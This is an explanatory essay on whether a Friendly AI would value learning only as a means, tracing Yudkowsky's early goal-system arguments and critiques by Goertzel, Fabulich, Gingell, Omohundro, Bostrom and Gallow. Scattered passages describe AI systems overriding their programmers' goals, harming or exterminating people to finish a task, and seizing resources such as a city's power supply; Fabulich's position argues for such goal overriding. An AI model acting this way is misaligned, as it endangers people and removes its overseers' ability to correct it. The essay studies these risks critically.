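# Would a Friendly AI learn and create knowledge only as a means to Friendliness?

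## The question, its terms and where it was first argued

In about 2000, the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name Friendly AI for artificial intelligence that benefits humans and does not harm them. He proposed building such a system around one final goal, Friendliness, from which all its other aims would follow. The system would have to learn a great deal, but Yudkowsky held that it would not need a separate goal of learning, because learning would help it to be Friendly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that this arrangement would last. He wanted an AI's highest values to be more general and to include the creation of new patterns.

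Two doctors illustrate the question. The first studies only to cure patients. She reads about a drug because someone in her care may need it, and if a colleague convinced her that a certain journal would never help any patient, she would drop it without regret. The second also studies to cure patients, but she loves the subject too, and she would keep reading about a disease after the last case had disappeared. On most working days nobody could tell them apart, since they read the same papers for the same patients. The difference shows when a piece of knowledge won't help cure anyone. Both doctors use learning as a means, so the question is whether a Friendly AI would learn only as a means, like the first doctor, or would also have (or need) some of the second doctor's love of the subject.

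### The terms

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This defines Friendliness by outward behaviour, so it leaves open how the AI works internally and does not require it to copy the human instincts for friendship. Yudkowsky quickly summarised Friendliness for human readers as the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity. In his working model, the AI should avoid causing people harm they have not chosen, act against such harm where it finds it, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. The capital letter distinguishes Friendliness, the AI's goal, from ordinary good nature.

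A supergoal is a goal that an agent values for itself. A subgoal is a state that the agent wants only because it expects that state to lead to another goal. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to make money. Later writers more often use the terms "final goal" and "instrumental goal" to mean much the same things.

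In Yudkowsky's scheme, an event inherits desirability from what the agent predicts it will lead to. In his example, an action A scores 23.75 and leaving it undone scores 8.94, a margin of 14.81 in favour of A. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, its desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the agent then lowers its estimate of A's score to 19, the margin falls to 10.06 and the desirability of E falls to 8.35, although nothing about E itself has changed. If E is a course of study, its desirability rises and falls in the same way, and drops to zero once the agent stops expecting the study to lead to anything desirable. Yudkowsky also treated subgoals as a convenience. An agent with enough computing power could do without them and judge each possible action directly by how far it would fulfil the supergoal.

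A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly. Alex_Altair's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI*, which summarises the 2001 text, also includes self-understanding and self-modification in the definition. Yudkowsky thought it most likely that a single seed AI would very quickly become far more powerful than humans, and he advised designers to prepare for this to happen within weeks or hours.

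"Transhuman" describes a mind substantially more capable than a human's. In his glossary, Yudkowsky distinguishes weak transhumanity, a gap like the one between Einstein and an average person, from strong transhumanity, a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. An argument about what a transhuman mind could manage without may well hold for strong transhumanity but fail for weak transhumanity.

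### Learning, discovery and self-improvement

The people who argued about this question seldom specified which kind of learning they meant. On 28 September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, described a seed AI for which optimising itself, rewriting a piece of code and playing chess were all part of a chain of subgoals leading to Friendliness. Two days later, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, wrote about curiosity and the need to "think, learn, and discover". Goertzel (2002), in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, summarised the same scheme using the subgoals of creating new ideas and staying alive.

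The question covers at least three activities. Learning facts means finding out what is already true, such as the right dose of a drug, the streets of a city or what a particular person wants. Creating knowledge means producing a theory, proof or design that nobody had before. Much of that work is thinking rather than observing, and whoever does it often cannot tell in advance how the result will be useful. Self-improvement means changing the learner. A person may only develop better study habits, but a seed AI would rewrite its own code, possibly including the part that contains its goal.

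The doctor example shows why an answer for one activity may not apply to the others. We can easily believe that she looks up a dose purely for her patient's sake. If she spends ten years on a theory of the immune system with no patient in mind, that is harder to explain the same way. And if she could operate on her own brain to become a better doctor, she would have to ask whether the person who woke up would still care about patients.

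### The mailing lists and the 2001 text

The argument started on the Extropians list, an e-mail list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits. In September 2000 the list had a long thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" One member, Jason Joel Thompson, asked whether a superior intelligence would not, by its nature, detect whatever limited it and find a way around it. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had co-founded that year, replied on 6 September. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wrote that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals, and complained that nobody else in the discussion seemed to be keeping track of the difference.

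At the end of the month Yudkowsky posed some harder problems about Friendly goal systems to the list, and Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI*, replied within hours. The exchange that bears most directly on learning came on 30 September. A member named Emlyn could not see how curiosity could be a subgoal for a seed AI and asked for more detail. Yudkowsky answered that curiosity was a means to general competence, which was a means to Friendliness. Emlyn had also suggested that a mind ought to have several conflicting top-level goals and that one alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky replied to the idea of conflict only with "Quintuple bonus BLEAH!", and to the last point with "Why on Earth not?" The thread raised the possibility of a second goal beside Friendliness, but nobody in that exchange developed it.

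By October the discussion had spread to SL4, another futurist e-mail list, where Yudkowsky and Goertzel were trading comments. Goertzel was then building an AI system at a company called Webmind. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message of 24 October, Yudkowsky (2000) reported a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky had suggested that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering with the work. Yudkowsky classed the story as a subgoal stomp, his term for pursuit of a subgoal that damages the supergoal it was meant to serve, and thought that Minsky had not got very far. But the story is an early example of a worry that bears on this question, that an AI might harm people in pursuit of knowledge.

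The long text grew out of these exchanges. In September 2000, Yudkowsky had set aside a larger paper to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced a draft for comment in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* on 18 April 2001, the subpaper was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. By the end of that month, Goertzel had told the Extropians list that a system able to rewrite its own code in ways people could not follow would probably turn its first goals into something rather different. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Friendly AI*, replied that he feared goals that any human would find worthless and stupid, not different goals as such.

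Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* came out on 15 June 2001. According to its version history, Yudkowsky had gathered the material on "cleanly causal goal systems" into its own section five days earlier. The claim about learning concerns these systems, in which a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to what. The opening pages include praise from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years but continued to disagree with it.

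In February 2002 a member of the Extropians list who wrote as Zero Powers argued that no supergoal could bind an AI that had become humanity's superior. Zero Powers assumed that the AI would be curious, "either as a sub- or supergoal", and did not think it mattered which. In March Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, posted to SL4 a draft book section on his new AI system, Novamente. It included a page on how the meaning of Friendliness might shift as a mind rewrote itself. On 3 May Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, objected to treating a self-improving mind as though it drifted at random, like a weather system.

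Goertzel's essay, from the same month, sets out his alternative, in which broad values rank highest and kindness to humans ranks lower. He presented it as speculation and credited the SL4 discussions of 2000 to 2002 and conversations with Yudkowsky and Peter Voss, another AI developer. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 6 May in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, mainly to dispute that a mind's highest goals must be its most abstract.

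Yudkowsky later disowned much of this work. On his homepage he advised readers to assume that a different person, who also happened to be named Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written anything of his from 2001 or earlier. His institute, which had meanwhile become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reissued *Creating Friendly AI* under the new name all the same, and some people there thought that it made points to be found nowhere else. A contributor to *cfai doc in siai faq*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody could properly understand Yudkowsky's next major proposal without it. (That proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.)

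So the 2001 text is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believes now. The part that matters for learning has held up better than most of the design around it, because it is close to a homemade version of expected utility theory. In that standard account, an agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by their probability. The question about learning applies to any agent that chooses this way.

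### "Can" and "would"

The question involves two claims. One is that learning *can* be a mere subgoal of Friendliness. Yudkowsky argued this to Emlyn in September 2000, saying that curiosity was a "perfectly reasonable subgoal" of Friendliness and therefore did not need a motive force of its own. A single workable design would establish this claim. Refuting it would require showing that every mind of this sort must fail to learn, or must learn too badly to do its job.

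The other claim is a prediction that learning *would* be a mere subgoal in a capable enough mind. This requires more, because the mind has to work out for itself what knowledge is worth, without a built-in drive to find things out, and the arrangement has to survive a long series of rewrites. The claim is trivially true if we stipulate that Friendliness is the only supergoal and always will be, since learning is then a subgoal by definition, if it is a goal at all. But that stipulation doesn't settle how much such a mind would learn, or whether its builders would give in and add some curiosity to get it working.

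One can accept something like the first claim and doubt the second, as Goertzel came close to doing in March 2002. He thought that suitable settings would make Novamente treat its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness, at least approximately, but said it was not clear that Friendliness would keep its meaning as the system changed itself. By May he was harsher and called Yudkowsky's ordering of values "intrinsically unworkable", still mostly because of what he thought would happen under self-modification.

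The words "capable enough" introduce a contrast between human and transhuman minds. Roughly, the argument is that people feel curiosity, which moves them to learn whether or not they can say what the knowledge is for, and that a human who tried to learn only by calculating the benefits would miss a great deal. A transhuman mind might calculate well enough not to need the feeling. The claim about learning could therefore be true of a Friendly AI but false of humans.

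None of the messages and essays described above states this contrast. Yudkowsky's replies to Goertzel in May 2002 are about the stability of goals and how abstract they should be. His answer to Zero Powers, *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (Yudkowsky, 2002), comes nearest. He remarked there that evolution had "instructed" humans to do certain things without "telling us why", so that people want for its own sake what had been, in evolutionary terms, a means to something else. His example was contraception, which lets people have sex without having children, and he did not extend the point to curiosity. He had also observed in the 2001 text that the human goal system has no clear level at which one could point to the supergoals. The contrast is a reconstruction from remarks like these and should not be attributed to any participant in the debate. It also leaves the threshold open, since a mind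 as far above us as Einstein was above the average person might still need its curiosity.

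## The case that a Friendly AI would learn because learning serves Friendliness

Yudkowsky first argued that learning is only a subgoal of Friendliness in a single sentence of his answer to Emlyn. He wrote that a mind needs curiosity to think, learn and discover, that doing these things makes it better at "manipulating reality", and that being better at this lets it be "more efficiently Friendly". Each of these three steps depends on a prediction that could turn out to be false.

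The case for curiosity as a means to discovery rests on the prediction that exploring turns up useful things that a narrower search would miss. A doctor who reads only about the disease she is treating, for example, will miss a paper on another disease that explains her patient's symptoms. The argument requires only that exploration improve the odds of a useful discovery enough to justify the time it takes, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's that a mind needs curiosity.

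The link from discovery to skill depends on the prediction that the AI can use what it learns. It could use most of chemistry, but not the number of leaves on a particular oak. Yudkowsky wrote of becoming "more generally efficient", though, so his claim is about discoveries taken together, and a few useless ones don't refute it.

Greater skill will serve Friendliness only if the AI has understood that goal correctly and still has it when it uses the skill. The prediction that the AI will meet both conditions is the only one of the three that connects learning to Friendliness, since the other two could be true of a mind with any goal. That prediction drew an objection within hours.

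Emlyn had also asked whether two goals could each be a partial subgoal of the other. Yudkowsky replied that they could, because subgoals have no desirability of their own and can form a hierarchy, a network or "strange loops", whichever best matches reality. Learning and skill form such a loop. An AI that understands optics can build a better telescope and use it to learn more. But the loop is valuable only because of what the AI eventually does for people.

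*Creating Friendly AI* gives a simpler reason to learn. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it sets the sponge on fire. Wanting a wet sponge more strongly would not help, because the mind is wrong about what fire does. Similarly, a Friendly AI with false beliefs about medicine would injure its patients while trying to help them, so it has a reason to learn the truth.

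### How desirability passes from Friendliness to learning

In Yudkowsky's arithmetic, the event E was worth about 12.29 because it had an 83 per cent chance of leading to the action A, which was worth 14.81. Suppose A is giving a patient the right drug and E is a study that would probably identify it. If reading a stack of old papers has a 50 per cent chance of leading to the study, the reading is worth about 6.15. Each earlier step multiplies the value by another probability, so the first steps in a long series are worth little unless each step is likely to lead to the next or the final benefit is very large.

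This calculation assumes that the patient would never get the right drug without the study. Yudkowsky later gives a stricter condition, that the AI must predict that the goal is more likely with the event than without it. If a colleague has a 40 per cent chance of identifying the drug anyway, the study raises the chance by 43 percentage points instead of 83, and its value falls to about 6.37. If the colleague has already found the drug, the study has no value. A doctor who loves the subject might continue the study to work out the answer herself, but a purely Friendly AI would ask the colleague.

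Desirability also doesn't always carry through from one link to the next. Yudkowsky pointed out that C may normally lead to B, and B may normally lead to A, while C never leads to A. Memorising a timetable for trains that stopped running in 1950 adds to what an AI knows, and knowing more usually helps it to help people, but nobody can use that timetable to catch a train. An AI that notices this will see no value in the timetable.

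In a cleanly causal goal system, "This study is desirable" is only a belief about what the study will lead to, so evidence can overturn it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a thought experiment about an AI that has a camera, a microphone and a computer monitor, and wants to make a loud noise. One stormy night it observes that flashes of light are often followed by noise. It becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noise, and expects that, if they do, a flash will produce noise 95 per cent of the time. It can make its own flashes with the monitor.

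If the noise has a utility of 100 and each flash has a utility of −1, flashing the monitor has an expected utility 74.24 higher than doing nothing, after a small correction for real lightning. So the AI flashes the monitor, but no noise follows. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, its confidence drops from 80 to about 17 per cent. Another flash is still about 15 better than doing nothing, so the AI tries again. After the second failure, its confidence is about 1 per cent and a third flash would be slightly worse than doing nothing, so it stops.

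The AI wanted only noise, yet it ran two experiments and learned that light does not cause thunder. It didn't need to feel curious to begin or frustrated to give up. But the example covers only the easiest kind of learning, because the AI already had a hypothesis that, if true, would have given it a way to get exactly what it wanted. Much of science starts without a hypothesis or a clear link to what the researcher wants.

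Yudkowsky contrasted this AI with one in which desirability spreads by association. Such an AI would come to treat flashes as desirable because they resemble something that comes with noise, and it would keep flashing the monitor even when no noise followed. He concluded that a clean goal system makes an AI smarter as well as safer. He also claimed that a clean system could match any feature of an associative one, and that a well-designed one would never run more than 1 per cent slower. He offered these claims as a challenge to other designers and did not prove them.

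### Why self-improvement should not be a second supergoal

Programmers may want a young seed AI to spend most of its time improving itself rather than helping the people around it. Yudkowsky argued that the AI should derive self-improvement as a subgoal of Friendliness. He advised the programmers to ask themselves why they want the AI to improve. Presumably they want it because a more powerful Friendly AI could do more for humanity later, and they can give the AI that same reason. He called the obvious alternative, making self-improvement a second supergoal ranked above Friendliness, a "hack", and an incorrect one. In his view there is never a good reason to make an AI want something for its own sake when the programmers want it as a means.

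An AI that has the reason can tell when the reason no longer applies. Suppose that an upgrade would tie up a hospital's computers for a week. An AI that wants to improve for its own sake has two goals in competition, and its choice depends on how heavily the programmers weighted each of them. An AI that wants to improve only for the sake of future patients will compare the people the upgrade would help with the people it would hurt. Yudkowsky stressed that Friendliness does not overrule other goals in such a system. A project that does more harm than good never becomes desirable in the first place, so there is nothing to overrule. (He warned that an AI given a task without the reason for it, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might exterminate humanity to get the task done.)

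An AI whose only supergoal is Friendliness might still spend nearly all its time improving itself, and an onlooker could easily mistake it for one that cared only about its own development. Suppose it can either help ten people today or make an improvement that will let it help an extra 1 per cent of the million people it expects to serve later. The improvement will help 10,000 people, a thousand times as many. In Yudkowsky's diagram of such a system, the largest desirabilities likewise come from future Friendliness, so most of the AI's present effort goes into self-improvement or, if it is a commercial product, into work for its users. The AI also keeps track of present Friendliness, which gives it direct experience of what being Friendly involves.

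Yudkowsky made this derivation conditional, since a more effective future AI is desirable only "if the future AI is Friendly". Suppose that the same improvement has a 10 per cent chance of altering the AI's goal, and that an AI with the altered goal would harm 100,000 people. The improvement would then help 9,000 people and harm 10,000 in expectation, so the AI should reject it or look for a safer one. If self-improvement were also a supergoal, the AI would have a further reason to go ahead, and that reason would be just as strong however many people were at risk.

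### Taking the programmers' word for it

A young AI has made few discoveries, so it may have no grounds for thinking that curiosity is useful. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell it so. In his scheme, the AI treats a programmer affirmation as evidence rather than a command, much as it treats an image from a camera. It estimates how likely it would be to receive those words if they were true and if they were false.

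In his worked example, the AI starts out only 10 per cent confident that "curiosity leads to discoveries", which means the statement is true in 10,000 of 100,000 possible worlds. The AI expects the programmers to affirm the statement in 90 per cent of those 10,000 worlds, deny it in 1 per cent and say nothing in the rest. In the 90,000 worlds where the statement is false, the AI expects them to deny it in 80 per cent, mistakenly affirm it in only 0.01 per cent (nine worlds) and say nothing in the rest.

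| What the programmers say | Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries | Worlds where it does not | The AI's new confidence that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does | 9,000 | 9 | 99.90% |
| It does not | 100 | 72,000 | 0.14% |
| Nothing | 900 | 17,991 | 4.76% |

When the AI hears the affirmation, it knows it is in one of the 9,009 worlds in the top row. Curiosity leads to discoveries in 9,000 of them, so its confidence rises from 10 to 99.90 per cent. Silence is also evidence, because the AI expects programmers to mention useful things. If they say nothing about curiosity, its confidence falls by about half.

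Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers. The 0.01 per cent matters most. As he put it, what counts is how much the AI would *not* expect to hear the statement if it were false. If the programmers wrongly affirmed the statement in 1 per cent of the worlds where it was false, there would be 900 mistaken affirmations instead of nine, and the AI's confidence would rise only to 9,000 in 9,900, or about 91 per cent. With a 10 per cent error rate, it would rise to just 50 per cent. The 90 per cent matters far less. If the programmers affirmed the statement in only 45 per cent of the worlds where it was true, the AI would still end up 99.80 per cent confident.

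An error rate of one in 10,000 would be hard for anyone to achieve, and perhaps especially for AI researchers judging curiosity. Most of them have built careers on their own curiosity and might well recommend it to a machine that it did not suit. An error rate of 1 per cent seems more realistic, though still optimistic. The derivation holds even at that rate, because an AI that is 91 per cent confident that curiosity leads to discoveries still has a good reason to try being curious.

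At first, the AI gets its estimate of the programmers' reliability largely from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky discussed this problem under the heading "An Unfortunate Circularity", but he did not think it was fatal, because the AI can check their record. If one in five statements they label 99 per cent certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99 per cent" as 80 per cent. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, even in a good cause. But he acknowledged that an AI with some earlier reason to think the programmers' word worthless might remain unconvinced however often they reassured it.

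Yudkowsky meant affirmations to be temporary. At first the programmers might say no more than "X will eventually lead to Friendliness; you're too young to understand why", and he gave curiosity as a good example of something a young AI might accept on their word. Experience would later confirm, refine or refute the statement. Once the AI had enough evidence of its own, the programmers' word would stop mattering and the statement would become an ordinary belief. Ideally, the AI would understand it well enough to reinvent it if somebody deleted it.

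### A means that usually fails

The AI that wanted a loud noise gave up after two failures. Exploration usually fails, so an AI that gave up on curiosity as quickly would learn very little. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself and asked whether curiosity would be stronger as an independent drive.

Yudkowsky's answer was that the programmers should tell the AI in advance that curiosity seldom works. The noise-making AI lost confidence quickly because its hypothesis implied a 95 per cent success rate. Suppose instead that the programmers affirm, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity works about once in a thousand tries but brings a huge benefit when it does. The AI then expects almost every try to fail, so a single failure barely lowers its confidence. By his figures, it takes 947 failures in a row to lower that confidence to 95 per cent, 6,086 to 10 per cent and 8,483 to 1 per cent.

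How long the AI should persist depends on what a discovery is worth. If each attempt uses 1 unit of resources and a discovery is worth 10,000 units, the first attempt has an expected return of 9.8 units (0.98 × 0.001 × 10,000). The return falls to the break-even point of 1 unit when the AI's confidence drops to 10 per cent, so it would stop after about 6,000 attempts without a success.

This reply also covers learning with no particular answer in view. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI which was curious only when it expected a particular answer "would truly be crippled". But the affirmation can be that certain kinds of exploring tend to produce discoveries, without specifying which ones. The AI can then browse, tinker and follow up oddities in a way that looks to a human like exploration for its own sake. After a few successes, it can start forming its own theories about which kinds of exploring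 are most useful. If that works, creating knowledge can be a subgoal just as looking up a dose is, though the AI has to justify it as a general policy rather than case by case.

The weak point is a fallback that Yudkowsky allowed. If the programmers could not find an honest set of affirmations that made the AI behave sensibly, they could affirm as a bare fact that the behaviour was "leading eventually to Friendliness". A critic could fairly call this a built-in drive under another name, since the AI would behave just as though it had one for the first few thousand failures. But an AI acting on a belief will stop once enough evidence has built up that exploring never helps anyone, while the same evidence need not weaken a drive. Yudkowsky also wanted the programmers' stated confidence to roughly match their real confidence, which would stop them from keeping the AI exploring forever by claiming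 to be certain.

### A hostile AI would learn too

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, responded to Yudkowsky's message to Emlyn by arguing that skill at manipulating reality serves hostility equally well. "A totally impotent devil is not much of a devil," he wrote. A hostile AI would need to think, learn and discover to be efficiently hostile. Leitl also complained that "Friendly" means different things to different people, and suggested that Yudkowsky call his version "Eliezer-Friendly".

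Leitl was right that the same reasoning works for a hostile goal. That would refute a claim that learning makes an AI Friendly, or proves that it is, but in the message Leitl was answering, Yudkowsky had said only that an AI which is already Friendly has a reason to learn. A Friendly AI still has that reason even if a hostile AI has one too, just as a surgeon has good reason to study anatomy even though a poisoner does too.

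By the following June, Yudkowsky had made the point part of his own theory. *Creating Friendly AI* has a short section on convergent subgoals, which appear under many different supergoals without anyone designing them, and it lists curiosity and self-enhancement among them. Yudkowsky thought this was useful to designers, because a behaviour that helps with almost any goal also helps with Friendliness and doesn't have to be specified. He also noted exceptions, such as an AI with a goal that it could achieve once and for all. It would have no reason to go on existing afterwards, let alone to go on learning.

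The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea in a March 2008 talk, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or finds a way to learn faster, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so it has a very strong reason to do both. It also has a reason to study itself first, because a careless change might alter its goal and spoil everything it did from then on. Omohundro thought that the same pressures would act on any sufficiently powerful system, whether its builders had used neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Giving the robot a revulsion against rewriting its own code would not do much to prevent self-improvement, since it might build another program to do the work for it.

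The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of these aims is cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions and is more likely to achieve its goals, and for similar reasons it will value many kinds of information. Bostrom made exceptions, for instance for knowledge that isn't worth the resources needed to acquire it. He expected the aim of cognitive enhancement to be strongest in an agent with fairly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky's proposed Friendly seed AI fits this description.

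Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. He observed that most adults file a tax return, but we would not normally say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. On Yudkowsky's account, a Friendly AI would study physics for the same sort of reason, because knowing physics would help it achieve Friendliness.

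Bostrom also held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. It follows that a very intelligent AI need not value scientific curiosity for its own sake. Its only final goal could be to calculate the digits of pi. It would still have good reasons to study computer science and engineering, because they would help it calculate more digits.

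So an AI's eagerness to learn is poor evidence that it is Friendly. As in the example of the programmers, evidence is worth little if we would have expected it anyway. If 95 per cent of Friendly AIs and 95 per cent of unfriendly ones would be eager to learn, then observing the eagerness does not change the odds that an AI is Friendly. Looking at what the AI studies may not help either, since an AI that wants to comfort people and one that wants to deceive them both need to understand psychology.

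Convergence may be weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom supposed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test it on an imaginary agent named Sia, whose basic desires are random. Gallow concluded that we should not consider Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her own cognitive enhancement. The result depends partly on which choices she has. A better mind is useful mainly for later decisions, so the benefit can appear only in a model that includes them.

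Even if Gallow is right, Yudkowsky's derivation mostly holds, because Friendliness is not a random desire but an open-ended goal that concerns the needs of a great many people, and an ignorant AI could not serve it well. Gallow's result would, however, make an AI's eagerness to learn slightly more informative, since it would suggest that the AI has one of the goals that learning helps achieve, which include Friendliness but also winning at chess and calculating pi.

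## The case that learning must be a goal in its own right

Yudkowsky's derivation describes a mind that is already thinking. The noise-making AI compares its options before it has found any use for comparing them, and a young AI has to interpret its programmers' words before it can learn from them that curiosity is useful. Some critics argued that only a love of ideas could start this earlier thinking. Others thought that designers should rank truth, or the creation of new patterns, above Friendliness.

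### A thinker must enjoy good ideas

In September 2000 Yudkowsky asked the Extropians to imagine a "Friendliness Seeker", an AI that starts out Friendly and aims to stay that way however its design changes. He asked what force could divert it from that aim. On 19 September, eleven days before Yudkowsky's answer to Emlyn, Matt Gingell (2000), in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, suggested boredom.

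Gingell held that curiosity and a sense of beauty are the only motives essential to intelligence. In his account, thinking means trying out ideas, recombining pieces of them, keeping the good ones and discarding the bad. He thought a mind does this because it enjoys hitting on a "right" idea and is frustrated when it fails to, and that without this drive it "wouldn't bother thinking". He considered all other motives, such as serving humanity or staying alive, arbitrary.

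He expected a superintelligence to be the same kind of thinker on a larger scale. He thought it would throw away any installed goals it was aware of because they "don't hold its attention", and he worried more that it would kill us out of boredom than out of a lust for power. As evidence, he pointed out that the other members of the list cared more about interesting books than about accumulating calories, and spent their energy arguing by e-mail instead of spreading their genes.

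The claim that a mind without curiosity would never think rests on a regress, which Gingell did not spell out. Suppose an AI studies chemistry only because it has concluded that chemistry will help it to be Friendly. Reaching that conclusion took thinking. If the AI did that thinking only because it had already concluded that it would be worthwhile, then that earlier conclusion took thinking too, and so on. An AI that needed a reason before every thought could never start thinking, so at least some of its thinking must begin before it has judged that thinking useful.

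This is true, but the thinking can start without a desire. A chess program begins comparing moves when somebody runs it. It doesn't enjoy comparing them, and it was the programmer who worked out that doing so wins games. The designers of a Friendly AI could likewise build in a process that generates possible actions, predicts their results and picks the one that best fulfils Friendliness. The regress then ends with the designers, who had their own reasons for building the process. Once it is running, the AI can evaluate whether learning more chemistry would be worth the time.

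We can test whether such a process differs from a final goal by asking what the AI would give up for it. Suppose someone offers the AI a new design that would think half as much and cure more patients. If thinking is only how the AI works, it will accept. If it also values thinking for its own sake, it will see the lost thinking as a drawback, as the doctor who loves her subject would, and may decline. The regress concerns only how thinking starts, so it gives us no reason to expect the second response.

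Gingell's loop raises a harder problem for designers because it includes liking good ideas. A thinker needs some way to sort ideas, since a search that kept them all would make no progress. The AI couldn't sort them by how much they would help people, because nobody can judge that for a half-finished proof. The designers would have to supply standards that the AI can apply immediately, such as whether an idea is new, simple or consistent with the evidence. An AI that constantly sorted its ideas this way would behave much like one that loved novelty and simplicity.

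The two would still differ in whether they could revise the standards. If the AI noticed that its preference for simple theories kept producing wrong diagnoses, and dropped the preference, simplicity was only a tool. If it could not or did not want to drop the preference, the designers would have built Gingell's drive unintentionally. Some inventive work may not need such preferences, because the inventor can choose among ideas by how well they serve a purpose. Yudkowsky described writing a program as reasoning from abstract design goals to new code. But that helps only when the inventor already knows what the invention is for.

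Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, later debated whether a highly intelligent machine could be obsessed with a single silly goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel argued that pursuing explicit goals takes far more computation than many other mental processes, so a real mind might have to run partly on processes that serve no explicit goal. If so, Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that derives everything from Friendliness is too simple. But this would not support Gingell unless the mind also had thinking as a goal.

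Gingell's prediction about boredom holds only if the drive to think outranks every other goal. In February 2002 Yudkowsky described the opposite worry, that without extra machinery an AI would keep its goals forever, even goals we would regard as "boring and stupid and wrong". An AI judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, and by that standard nearly every change looks like a loss. A machine that wanted only to count raindrops would not tire of counting. To give it up for something more interesting, it would have to want interesting things more than it wanted to count. The list members who chose a book over a date already wanted interesting things, but Gingell gave no reason why every mind must.

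### Truth above Friendliness

Gingell thought a mind would put discovery first whether or not its makers liked it, while Dan Fabulich thought its makers should want it to. His message of 28 September 2000 answered a problem Yudkowsky had posed about chess. The best way to play does not depend on whether the player is ultimately Friendly or hostile, so an AI that plays a lot of chess will build up rich knowledge of the game while its idea of Friendliness stays simple and brittle. Yudkowsky asked whether a later, superintelligent version might favor the subgoals over Friendliness.

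Fabulich replied that it would and that this was "a feature, not a bug". He wanted the AI to work out goals for itself. If it reasoned that the meaning of life was X, X had to be able to overwrite whatever top goal the programmers had given it. He hoped the AI would keep Friendliness in mind "as it pursues its TRUE goal: the truth".

Fabulich was writing about the meaning of life, so by "the truth" he probably meant the truth about what is worth doing. If he meant every truth, the AI would have a reason to learn even trivial facts, such as how many leaves each oak has. Even on the narrower reading, his plan is safe for humans only if ethics turns out a certain way.

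An AI can find its true purpose only if it has one. If nothing is worth doing apart from what somebody happens to want, the AI will search forever or adopt a mistaken answer as its goal. The AI must also be able to recognise the right answer, and there is no agreed way to test a claim about the meaning of life by experiment, as physicists test their theories.

Knowing the answer must then change what the AI does. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* illustrates the difficulty with a cruise missile. We don't expect its trigger to block the explosion because people will die, but what would an "ultra-smart bomb" do? If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, the bomb could fully understand that killing is wrong and still go off. Fabulich wanted a design in which whatever the AI concluded could replace its top goal. This partly avoids the problem, because moral knowledge would only have to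 motivate a mind built to act on it, rather than every mind.

Such a design makes the content of the true morality very important. Suppose the truth is that we should maximise happiness, and that the most efficient way is to replace people with machines that are always content. An AI built to Fabulich's plan would do so, and it might be right, but the plan would not be safe for us. For the plan to be safe, the true morality has to protect people who already exist, and something else has to protect them until the AI discovers it. Without that interim protection, the AI might seize a city's power supply to run its moral philosophy, much like the machine in Minsky's story about the Goldbach conjecture.

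That makes five conditions. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the ones before it do, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even when each assumption it depends on is likely to hold.

One clear advantage of Fabulich's plan is that it lets an AI correct mistakes in its top goal. Yudkowsky wanted that too. By 2002 he was describing a Friendly AI that treats its current goals as an approximation, so it can discover that it has misunderstood Friendliness. That AI would study ethics to be Friendly, whereas Fabulich's could conclude from studying ethics that Friendliness was a mistake.

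### Abstract values at the top

Fabulich expected an AI to discover its highest values, whereas Goertzel wanted to choose lasting ones in advance. Goertzel (2002) based the choice on what he called the dual network, a structure he considered essential to minds. In a dual network, concepts form both a hierarchy, with abstract concepts above concrete ones, and a web of links through which lower concepts can influence higher ones. Control roughly follows the hierarchy. If the concept of life covers people and cows, the part of the mind that deals with life will have a good deal of control over the parts that deal with people and cows.

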